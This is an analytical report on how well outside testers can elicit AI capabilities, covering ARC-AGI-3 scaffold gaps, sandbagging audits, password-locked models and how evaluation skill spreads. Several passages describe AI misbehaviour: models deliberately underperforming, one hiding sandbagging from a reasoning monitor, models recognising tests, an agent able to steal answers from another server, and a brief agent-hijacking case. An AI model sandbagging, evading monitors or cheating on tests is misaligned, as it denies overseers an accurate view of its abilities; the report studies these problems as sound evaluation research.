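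OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarises a long record instead of deleting part of it, as the standard scaffold does. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI ran this test itself and had an obvious interest in a higher score, but its diagnosis is easy to believe, and it is the best example here of experience inside a developer making a difference. The staff had good reason to doubt the score because they knew that the company trains its models to keep their reasoning, so losing it would hurt performance. They had also seen the same fault before, when another public benchmark gave a surprisingly low score and its scaffold turned out to drop the reasoning. Someone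 without that background could have read the same transcripts and concluded that the low score reflected a real limit of the model.

In Collins's terms this looks like mismatched salience, though neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize describes it that way. The two settings are documented features that any software developer can use, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. But an outsider might not have known that they mattered so much for this task, much as the laser builder with the capacitor on his bench could have looked up inductance but didn't know to worry about the wire.

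ARC Prize chose a generic scaffold on purpose, though. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's results by saying that its official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. There was some argument over whether it had used an older style of OpenAI interface that lacked useful features. Either way, ARC Prize was trying to compare models under equal conditions rather than get the most out of GPT-5.6 Sol, so its score doesn't show how good its staff would be at elicitation if they tried.

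### One model, two scores

By September 2026 ARC Prize was running OpenAI's newest model both ways. The second setup, which it calls a provider adapter, uses the model developer's own features for managing long tasks. For OpenAI's models, these features are the same two settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the following results on unpublished games at each of the model's reasoning effort levels. Costs are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

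| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, adapter | Cost, standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

These figures support OpenAI's account better than its own experiment did, because ARC Prize produced them on games that nobody outside the organisation could practise on. The adapter beat the standard setup and cost less at every level. It used 49% fewer tokens on games that both setups solved. Astra scored 34 points more in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard setup with maximum effort.

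The increase in the last row, from 35.2% to 96.7%, is a little odd. If the model wasn't reasoning before its moves, there should have been little reasoning to keep. Perhaps compaction caused most of the increase, or the two setups differ in some other way that matters. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize reports separate scores for the two settings on Astra, so even this well-documented gap isn't fully explained. Chance could also account for some of the smaller differences, because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run.

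ARC Prize does not say in its testing policy or its report on Astra who wrote the adapter, the code that connects OpenAI's features to ARC Prize's own open-source software for running ARC-AGI-3 tests. Press coverage often credits the adapter to OpenAI, which designed the features and had built its own version of the test around them in July. It is probably safest to describe the adapter as a way to use OpenAI's features in a test run by an outside team. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI labs, though its policy says that donors have no influence over its methods.

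The gap has lasted into the next generation of models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, released in November, at 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached that score with an adapter and got 70.3% in the standard setup. Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell further, from 97.5% to 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%, although GPT-6.2 is ahead of it in the results table. So the setup changes which company appears to have the best model.

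ARC Prize says that the two setups measure different things, and it now publishes both scores. The standard setup tests whether a model can manage its own notes through a minimal interface, which ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should be able to do. A safety tester usually needs to measure what a model can do with the developer's added features, because an attacker would use whatever features the developer sells. Suppose ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous ability and a company had promised stronger safeguards at a score of 80%. Astra would have fallen well short of that threshold in the standard setup but easily exceeded it with the adapter.

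Readers can also be misled by comparing scores from different setups. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the standard setup. With the standard setup for both, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. That is still an enormous improvement, but a good deal of the apparent progress between the two models came from a change in elicitation.

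### Why some gaps are huge and others are close to nothing

METR found that better tools added perhaps 8 points in 2024 and that developers' scaffolds made no clear difference in 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, two settings added 25 points or more. These results started from different baselines. METR was trying to improve setups that already worked reasonably well, while the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup removes something that OpenAI's models rely on. The open-source scaffold that did so badly in 2024 had a similar problem until METR fixed its handling of long output.

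If this reading is right, refining an adequate scaffold usually brings modest gains, and the big losses come from setups that limit the model in ways that are easy to miss. A tester would then need to notice when her setup is holding the model back, but she wouldn't need to match the developer's best engineer. Noticing can be hard, because a model that has lost its memory looks a lot like one that can't learn. This is only an inference from a handful of comparisons, most of them from two organisations.

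### Outsiders with their own software

Outside teams can also beat a model's official score without any adapter from the developer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has an official score of 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the company's software raised this to 99.95%, though the company was promoting that software. TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with Nvidia's scaffold, up from a score of 30.2%.

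The size of these gains is hard to interpret. ARC Prize bases official scores on private games, so a company that runs the benchmark itself would normally have only the public ones. The two Opus 5 scores may therefore come from different games. A company can also practise repeatedly on the public games, and a scaffold tuned to them may do less well on new ones. Strands Agents was also writing after OpenAI had published its diagnosis, since it mentions Astra's custom setup, so its engineers may have known what to fix.

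Despite these doubts, the results are evidence against the idea that only a developer's own staff can get the most from its model. Companies that had no part in making Claude found their own way to raise its score, although OpenAI's own staff found the fault in OpenAI's case.

ARC Prize's annual competition tests outsiders differently, by offering prizes to anyone who can do well with software that runs offline. According to Faisal, 8,466 teams entered its two contests in 2026. A team called Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored in the standard setup. Several smaller commercial models scored far lower in ARC Prize's table, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81% and Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.42%.

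The contest uses its own private games, so these scores aren't strictly comparable. Competitors can also train systems for this kind of puzzle, which goes well beyond getting more out of a finished model. The winners had expertise in the task and plenty of time to apply it, so the contest is the closest the ARC-AGI-3 results come to specialists beating a developer. But it is quite different from a security expert testing a general-purpose model for hacking ability.

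Elaborate software did not always help the competitors either. Partway through the year, ARC Prize awarded a prize to an entry built on a template that ARC Prize had supplied for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The entry added a lot of software to the template, but its best run used a profile that turned all the additions off. Its author also found that scores on the public games did not predict leaderboard scores well. Any outside team that tunes its scaffold on a small set of examples could be misled in the same way.

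Sometimes the model can build much of the scaffold itself. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third setup, called PRO-LONG, in which it could write and run code. In one maze game, Astra first wrote a program to navigate, then added others for combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize had to think of giving it somewhere to run code, but didn't have to design the tools. ARC Prize points out that the results reflect the model and its tools together, since its human testers had no similar tools.

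### Tokens, money and settings that are not for sale

Extra tokens made surprisingly little difference to agents' scores in METR's experiments, although an outside tester short of money might expect a small budget alone to lower them. In 2024 METR allowed 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what it thought an efficient solution needed, and scores had levelled off by that point. METR found this by rescoring the same runs under a range of smaller budgets, counting any run that hadn't finished within the budget as a failure.

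This method takes little extra compute because it reuses the same runs, but it works best if the agents aren't told their limit, as was the case in 2024. In the 2026 comparison, METR told the agents how many tokens they had left. An agent running low may then rush to submit something, which makes the scores jump near the end. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off at its limit of 8 million tokens, so METR ran the test again with 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

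This doesn't carry over to every task. The hacking agents that Kirgis and colleagues mention kept improving as their token budgets grew, perhaps because such an agent can often detect that an attack has failed and try another. More tokens help less when an agent has settled on a bad plan, as Opus 4.5 did in Claude Code. A tester can't assume that results on her own tasks will level off at the same point as another team's.

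Extra spending didn't make up for a poor setup on ARC-AGI-3 either. Astra's standard runs each cost more than the adapter run at the same reasoning level. But budgets limit who can test at all. Even the cheapest run cost over $17,000 at retail prices, so an organisation that kept strictly to the $10,000 limit per run in ARC Prize's testing policy couldn't have completed any of them.

Some of what developers can do with their models isn't for sale. TNW relays a report by Fortune, which compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 and found five changed figures. One was GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench, which had gone from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a level of reasoning effort that OpenAI doesn't sell for that model. OpenAI told Fortune that it was considering changing the figure back. An outside tester who got 5.5% with the best setting on sale would have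 done nothing wrong, and more skill at prompting wouldn't have given her access to the higher setting.

The same announcement gave three different scores over time for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the mathematics test FrontierMath. OpenAI first reported 87.8%, then 78% and finally 83%. It told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the scaffold and the run. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were less charitable and called the practice of rerunning tests until the number improves "benchmaxxing". Under either explanation, an outsider who scores a few points below a developer's published figure may not have an elicitation problem.

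Many academics are further behind simply because they test weaker models. *Frontier Lag* used an index of general capability to compare the models in 12,668 papers with the best public model at the time of testing. The median paper's model trailed the best one by 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Among the 746 papers that stated their testing dates, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who record the date may also choose models more carefully, or the estimated dates for the other papers may exaggerate the lag.

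Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on. In Astra's standard runs, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending only on the reasoning setting. Without knowing that setting, a reader can't tell whether a low score comes from the model, the tester's lack of skill or a setting the tester didn't change.

### People who steer

In all these comparisons, the model worked by itself once someone had set it up. Many people instead elicit a model's abilities by talking to it, and the beginners in the Boston laboratory trial may have been bad at that. The trial couldn't measure how far they fell short of what the models could do alone, because a chatbot can't do physical lab work.

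The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to grasp what the user wants. He found it highly useful for people who can set up a task so that this doesn't matter, or who know how to "extract the intelligence". Most of the feedback he had seen was negative, even though the model did very well on benchmarks. This is one writer's impression of other people's opinions, but it suggests that a model can score very well on a well-built test and still disappoint people who don't know how to use it.

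If developers' staff have an advantage from months of daily use, it might be largest when they supervise the model as it works. Codex and Claude Code are both designed for a person to check and correct their work, but METR ran them without one, so its comparison would have missed this advantage. An OpenAI engineer who has used Codex for a year might fix a failing run with a one-sentence instruction, while a newcomer might not notice that the run is failing.

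### What explains each difference

The cases can be sorted by their most likely explanation. The last column is a judgement, because nobody designed these comparisons to separate the causes.

| Model and comparison | Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, raw and after OpenAI's post-training | 5% to 30% | Access to training |
| GPT-4, before and after METR's improvements | 30% to 38% | Outsiders' tools, prompts and extra training, or chance |
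| Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, METR's scaffolds and the developers' | No significant difference | Both kinds of scaffold were adequate |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before and after OpenAI changed two settings | 13.3% to 38.3% | A handicap in the setup, which insiders recognised |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard setup and adapter | 62.7% to 99.9% | ARC Prize's deliberate choice of a neutral setup |
| Opus 5, official score and Strands Agents' own | 30.16% to 99.95% | Outsiders' software, perhaps on different games |
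| GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, two reasoning levels | 5.5% to 11.5% | Access to a setting that isn't for sale |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of experience inside a developer. In the 2024 experiment, OpenAI's staff could use kinds of training that METR couldn't. In the 2026 comparison, METR had the developers' software but not their people. The Astra results come from one organisation running two setups, so they don't compare teams. MacKenzie and Spinardi had a similar problem with the Soviet and British bombs, because differences in money and design hid any effect of personal contact.

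OpenAI's diagnosis of the puzzle games comes closest, because its staff read the same kind of records as ARC Prize and reached a different conclusion. But OpenAI was looking for a reason to doubt the score and ARC Prize wasn't, so the difference could be due to motive rather than experience. Separating motive from experience would require asking a capable outside team to get the highest score it could from the same model, without telling it about the two settings, and seeing how long it took to find them.

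## How can a tester know that it has elicited enough?

OpenAI's staff doubted their model's 7.8% score on ARC-AGI-3 because they had seen it do much harder things elsewhere. A tester with a new model often has no such reason to doubt a low score. She tries some improvements, then has to decide whether the model can't do the task or she hasn't found how to elicit the ability. Physicists had a similar problem in the early 1970s, when they disagreed about whether anyone had detected gravitational waves.

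### The experimenters' regress

Joseph Weber, of the University of Maryland, used large metal cylinders to look for gravitational waves. A passing wave should squeeze and stretch a cylinder by far less than the width of a nuclear particle, and the cylinder should then keep ringing like a tuning fork. From the late 1960s Weber reported signals that he believed came from these waves. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing.

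Either Weber's signals weren't gravitational waves or the other detectors weren't good enough to pick them up. To decide, physicists needed to know which detectors worked. But a working detector is one that gives the right result, and they disagreed about what the right result was. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress, and thought experimenters could argue indefinitely about whose experiments were adequate. The laser builders never had this problem because nobody disputed what a working laser should do.

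Weber's critics tried to break the circle by calibration. They put pulses of known energy into their detectors and showed that their own analysis could find them, while Weber's could not. They also tried Weber's analysis on their own data and still saw no waves. In *Paper 3*, his commentary on the case, Collins argues that even this need not have settled the matter. An electrical pulse is only a substitute for a gravitational wave, and Weber could have held out longer by denying that the two affect a detector in the same way. Allan Franklin, a physicist who writes about the philosophy of experiment, criticised Collins's account. Collins replied that he had never claimed that the critics were irrational or that replication is impossible.

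In AI testing, a low score may mean that the model is weak or that the tester elicited its abilities poorly. She can't check the score against the model's true ability, because that is what she is trying to find out. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the ability itself. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary isn't. A tester can therefore show that a model has a capability by finding one reasonable prompt that works, but to show that it lacks the capability, she would have to rule out every reasonable prompt she hasn't tried.

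This problem is milder than the one Weber's colleagues had, though, because they disputed both his positive results and their own negative ones. When a model breaks into a test computer, everyone can usually agree that it did.

### Why a high score proves more than a low one

Mistakes in AI tests, like those in the sapphire experiments, usually make the result too low. A model is unlikely to write a working attack by accident, but it can fail for many reasons unrelated to its ability.

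Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have a dangerous ability or to lack it. If the model has it, her elicitation has a 30% chance of bringing it out. If the model lacks it, there is a 2% chance that a fault in the test produces a high score anyway. A high score should then raise her estimate from 50% to about 94%, but a low score should reduce it only to about 42%. If her elicitation had a 90% chance of success, the same low score would reduce her estimate to about 9%. These probabilities are invented, but they show that a low score is stronger evidence that the ability is absent when the elicitation was more likely to bring it out.

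OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, calls its capability results "a lower bound on potential capabilities". One result shows how hard it can be to interpret a low score. The model had to say which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Astra scored 0%, while its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.6%. Picking one protein at random would have scored 20%. A version of Astra trained not to refuse requests also scored 0%, so refusals can't explain the score, and OpenAI doesn't offer another explanation. Astra may be worse at this task, or something about the test may have kept it from using an ability it has.

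A tester can count refusals and adjust a score for them, but can't do the same for good prompts that no one has thought of. On OpenAI's 60-question test of tacit laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.3%, below the experts' 80%, but it had refused or only partly answered many questions. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, a deliberately generous adjustment, the score rose to 90%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores, which would give about 86% here. Either adjustment puts Astra above the experts.

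### When a high score is wrong

Collins contrasted the sapphire measurement with experiments on telepathy, where information can leak to the subject in many ways and produce a false success. An AI test has the same weakness if the model can access the answers.

A model may score well on a test because it saw the problems in training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws in a browser component, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. OpenAI thinks that exposure to old flaws may have inflated this score. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two flaws that nobody had known about, so its ability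 was real even if the 100% overstated it.

The test can also contain a hint. In the protein task, the name of a setting visible to the model included "single_true", and some unfinished versions of Astra inferred from it that only one protein would bind. OpenAI found the leak by reading transcripts and is retiring the test.

A model can also cheat. OpenAI built a hacking test in which the agent had a permitted target but could also break into a separate server and steal the answer. A program that checked only the answer would count the theft as a success. The theft would show some hacking ability, though not the one the tester meant to measure.

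Grading errors can raise or lower a score. OpenAI found that the public grading program for SEC-bench Pro, another hacking test, couldn't accurately determine whether a model had found a flaw in the intended part of the code. OpenAI added an AI agent to examine each case more closely.

A tester can look for all these faults by checking how the model got the answer in each of its successes. This job is finite, and completing it makes a high score very good evidence. Reading failures is less conclusive because a fixable fault can look like a real limit, as with the transcripts that METR asked testers to sort.

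### Practising on abilities that somebody has hidden

Weber's critics calibrated their detectors with pulses of known energy, and elicitors can similarly test their methods on models whose abilities they know. Greenblatt and colleagues made models imitate a much weaker model unless given a password, then tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password. Because the researchers could measure each model's performance with the password, they knew how much ability there was to recover.

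Fine-tuning worked surprisingly well on these models. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, though multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Weak demonstrations left the models well short of their real ability, however many the researchers used. Without demonstrations, the researchers could often make progress by rewarding correct answers, but only if the locked model sometimes answered correctly.

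*The Elicitation Game* (2025) applied this approach to models with more resistant locks. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues then made the exercise more like a real test by not telling the testers which models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged on some tasks, and the team gave the other three, which were harmless, odd habits such as using double negatives to mislead the testers. The other team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers without training the models. It classified one of the five correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

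The testers did much better at recovering the abilities than at identifying the sandbaggers. Training on a single correct demonstration from the relevant test restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. But a tester who only wants to find out what a model can do doesn't need to know why it was underperforming.

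A method that works on one kind of lock may fail on another. Training models to stop refusing requests had unlocked programming ability in *The Elicitation Game*, but it didn't work on the models in Taylor and colleagues' study.

Test models may also be too easy to unlock. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that if a few rounds of prompting can unlock a test model, a method's success on it is little evidence that the method would work on a more capable one. A method's failure is also little evidence against it if training destroyed the ability instead of hiding it. They trained a model to withhold software flaws only when a weaker overseer would miss them. Before this training, the model found about 71% of the hard flaws, and the overseer found about 8%. The trained model resists prompting and some kinds of further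 training, though Finke and colleagues don't expect it to withstand every method.

With figures like these, a team could measure its own skill. If it raised the score from 8% to 50%, for example, it would have recovered 42 of the 63 hidden points, or two-thirds. The team might not find the same share of an ordinary model's hidden abilities, however. A locked model is a substitute for a naturally hidden ability, as an electrical pulse was for a gravitational wave, and the two may not behave alike. Greenblatt and colleagues cautioned that their models followed a simple rule and had received special training in the abilities they hid, which may have made those abilities easier to bring back. Small models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock.

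Researchers still rely on these substitutes. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tests a new method on models with the same two kinds of lock as those in *The Elicitation Game*. It doesn't use the password even to set up the method, since a tester who knew the password wouldn't need to elicit anything.

Locked models also can't show whether an elicitor would notice a bad scaffold, because the lock is in the model, not in the scaffold. The biggest gaps on ARC-AGI-3 came from the setup around the model. A tester could practise for this by having a colleague secretly damage the scaffold of a model she knows well, then timing herself as she looks for the fault. This suggestion is an inference from the ARC-AGI-3 results, but the exercise would take little effort.

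### Reporting the effort

Collins wanted physicists to report how hard a result had been to get. An elicitor could do the same for a low score, so that readers can judge how seriously to take it. An invented entry might read:

> Two people worked for three weeks and tried 40 combinations of prompt and scaffold. The score rose from 20% to 55% over the first 25, and none of the last 15 raised it by more than one percentage point. The best combination took four days to find.

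The 15 failures at the end are the most useful part. If the team had picked its ideas at random, and more than about 18% of the untried ideas would have helped, it would have had less than a 5% chance of failing 15 times in a row. But teams try the ideas that occur to them, so the last 15 may all have been variations on one idea. Checkhov distrusted steady readings for a similar reason.

Some testers already report part of this. Taylor and colleagues gave the person-hours for each stage of their game. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, had three days with Astra, including two with fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read. The UK AI Security Institute said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Readers who know these limits should give little weight to a failure to find something in three days. But hours alone are a poor measure, because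 an experienced elicitor might try more in a day than a beginner does in a week. Testers would tell readers more by reporting the number of different approaches they tried and the score after each.

### Several teams

A developer could also give the model to several teams and see whether any of them gets more out of it. Suppose each team has a 0.3 chance of finding the setup that works. If three teams work independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.7³ = 0.343. It would take nine teams to bring that chance below 5%.

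If the three teams have the same training and blind spots, one team's failure almost guarantees the others', and the chance that all three miss can stay at 0.7. For the tester who started at 50%, three independent low scores would reduce her estimate to about 27%, but three from teams that think alike would leave it at 42%, the same as after a single low score.

Real teams would probably fall somewhere in between. Even distant groups can share a problem, as the Western laboratories did with sapphire. Their agreement made the low figure look more reliable than it was. OpenAI and SecureBio both tested Astra on SecureBio's virology questions and got similar scores, about 60% and 58% excluding refused questions. This suggests that neither made a gross error in running the test. But because they used the same questions, their agreement is weaker evidence of what a different approach might have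 found.

People who used to work for the developer probably know its models better than other testers do, but they may also have learned the same habits. Suppose three former employees each have a 0.5 chance of finding the right setup, but think so alike that they either all find it or all miss it. The chance that they all miss it is 0.5, compared with 0.343 for three independent teams that each have a 0.3 chance of finding it. One former employee working separately from two of those teams would do better than either group, with a 0.245 chance that all of them miss it. A government institute should therefore hire some former employees of each developer, but not draw its staff mainly from one developer. It should also let its teams finish a first attempt before they compare notes, since sharing a scaffold or guide can lead them to miss the same things.

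When teams disagree, elicitors can often settle the matter without judging one another's competence, which Collins and Evans think scientists must do. If one team gets 60% and two get 20%, and a check finds no leaks or cheating behind the 60%, the model can do what it did for that team, so the teams don't need to vote or average their scores. The team with the highest score should still rerun its setup on new tasks, because the highest of several scores is partly luck.

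### Models that recognise a test

All these methods work best if the model performs as well as it can. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and a model could hide an ability from every team. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra's figure rose to 50.6% at maximum effort. Apollo was testing for deception rather than ability, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way.

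OpenAI also told Astra to underperform, to see whether anyone could detect it. Astra's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitoring program that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was following instructions in these experiments, so they show that it could hide an ability but not that it has tried to without being told.

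Deliberate underperformance would weaken each of the remedies. A team that had calibrated itself on models with a fixed lock might do worse against a model that adapted to the team's methods. A long run of failed attempts would be weak evidence of inability if the model was holding its score to a preset level. Failures by three unrelated teams wouldn't be independent evidence either, because the same model would have caused them all.

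Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on possible sandbagging in dangerous-capability tests. In *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on that card, Mowshowitz thought major sandbagging would be very hard to disguise across so many different tests, with so many earlier results for comparison, unless the model were much smarter. That is reasonable for a large, general drop in performance, but it would help less if a model held back on one narrow dangerous skill, where there might be only a few tests and no obvious score to expect.

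For now, Taylor and colleagues recommend training a model on correct answers to the test. This requires deeper access than many outside testers have, and someone has to supply the answers. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that supplying them may be impossible once a model's hidden abilities exceed those of any human. Taylor and colleagues also warn that their locked models may have been easier to elicit than a model that was sandbagging for reasons of its own.

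### How developers justify their effort

Outsiders can learn little from developers' published safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. On risk analysis and evaluation, the median was 17%, and a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored only 39%. These figures cover much more than elicitation, and a company may do more than it has promised. But Stelling and colleagues found the commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept them.

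Reports on particular models are more specific. OpenAI says that it tried various elicitation methods on Astra, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". For some biology tests it used versions trained not to refuse, and in ExploitBench it gave the model five attempts at each flaw and combined the results. These choices are sensible, but a reader can't tell from them how many setups OpenAI tried or whether the scores were still rising when it stopped.

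Even a clearly described effort can turn out to be weak. In 2024 Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and it described this method well enough for outsiders to spot a problem. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that demonstrations from a weaker model often left much of a locked model's ability hidden, and they said this weakened the conclusions one could draw from Anthropic's test.

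Stelling and colleagues say that thresholds should include a safety margin, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A margin would also allow for weak elicitation. If a company wanted stronger safeguards for any model that could solve half of a set of hacking problems, it could apply them once its testers got a model to solve 35%. But it is hard to choose the size of the margin. On ARC-AGI-3, the scores from Astra's two setups differed by 36 points at maximum effort. A margin that large would trigger the safeguards at 14%, a score that many harmless models might reach. A developer could defend a smaller margin by showing how much its testers usually miss on models with known hidden abilities, and how hard they tried on the model being tested.

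## How does elicitation skill reach outside testers, and how soon does it go out of date?

In July 2026 OpenAI found that the choice of two settings was limiting its model's performance on ARC Prize's puzzle games, and it published an explanation. By September ARC Prize was testing OpenAI's newest model with both settings on. One piece of elicitation skill had passed from a developer to an outside tester in about two months, through writing and code. Most of what testers need to learn isn't recorded this way. Elicitation skill can spread in much the same ways as laser-building skill did, when builders changed jobs, visited one another, worked together, telephoned, copied apparatus and taught themselves.

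### People who change jobs

Someone who has tested models inside a developer can bring nearly everything she knows to a new employer. She brings unrecognized knowledge in her habits, and she can pass on ostensive knowledge by reading transcripts beside a colleague. She also knows what to ask about, so she can repair mismatched salience. But she may not be free to share concealed knowledge, the simplest kind, because companies commonly require departing staff to keep trade secrets. Hiring may therefore work best for transferring the knowledge that is hardest to write down.

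Outside testers have had people from AI labs from early on. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the UK AI Security Institute. METR's own scaffolds later compared well with Claude Code and Codex, though nobody can say how much of that is due to Barnes's time at OpenAI.

The American government tried to hire a former insider in April 2026, and it went badly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, is responsible for developing the government's ability to test AI. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. Burns had relevant experience from OpenAI, where he was the first author of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a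 study of how to elicit a strong model's capabilities with supervision from a weaker one.

Burns lasted four days, according to a letter from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) to the commerce secretary. An official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* relays a Washington Post report that Burns was forced out after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. If the Post was right, he lost the job because of the experience that made him useful. His replacement, Chris Fall, came from a research nonprofit and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall resigned in July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and the director of NIST took over as acting head.

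A director wouldn't have spent his time reading transcripts, so we can learn little from the episode about how much skill a former insider brings. It shows that a government may reject such a hire for reasons unrelated to skill. Frequent changes in leadership also make it harder to keep a team together, and the bioweapons programs suggest that some of a team's knowledge isn't held by any one member.

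People also move to the developers. According to the contributor notes in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with thirteen writers, one writer has since joined Anthropic, another has joined California's emergency services office, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. These are policy specialists, but an institute that trains good elicitors can expect to lose some of them to developers.

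A temporary placement avoids this problem because the visitor goes home afterwards. Like hiring, it can transfer ostensive and unrecognized knowledge, and it gives the visitor a chance to learn things she didn't know to ask about. But there is little public record of testers' stays at AI developers, and the best evidence about placements still comes from older fields. The Glasgow physicists succeeded only after repeated visits, and the Belgian biologist couldn't repeat at home what he had learned in New York.

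A visiting AI tester could easily have the Belgian's problem. Suppose she learns to test a model with the developer's internal tools, a version of the model that never refuses, and colleagues who can explain an odd result within minutes. When she returns to an institute that has a public interface and a monthly budget, some of her new skill will depend on things she no longer has. She would learn more from a placement if she brought her own institute's scaffold and spent part of the time making it work there.

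### Working on the same test

National institutes can learn from one another by running a test together. In July 2025 several members of what is now the International Network jointly tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The institutes published lessons about how to run such tests and did not try to rank the models.

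When two institutes run the same agent on the same tasks and get different scores, they can compare settings and transcripts until they find what they did differently. This can correct mismatched salience and bring out unrecognized knowledge that neither team would have mentioned. But if no developer takes part in a joint test, the institutes can pass on only what one of them already knows, and both may be missing the same thing.

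Developers' staff can help by talking to testers during a test. OpenAI described two such collaborations in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). CAISI's staff had learned from early access how ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, was built. When they tested it, they found two new security flaws, which at first seemed useless because of OpenAI's other protections. They combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

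The UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI let it see the internal safety monitor's reasoning and switch off selected protections. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its safeguards in response to some of them.

The account is OpenAI's own, and both teams were trying to break protections rather than measure an ability. Still, both teams depended on things a tester can't see from outside. Conversation conveys concealed knowledge well if the developer is willing to share it, but it corrects mismatched salience only if the developer's staff can see what the tester is doing. An engineer who hears that "the score seems low" can offer general advice, but if she sees the transcript, she may notice at once that the scaffold deletes the model's reasoning.

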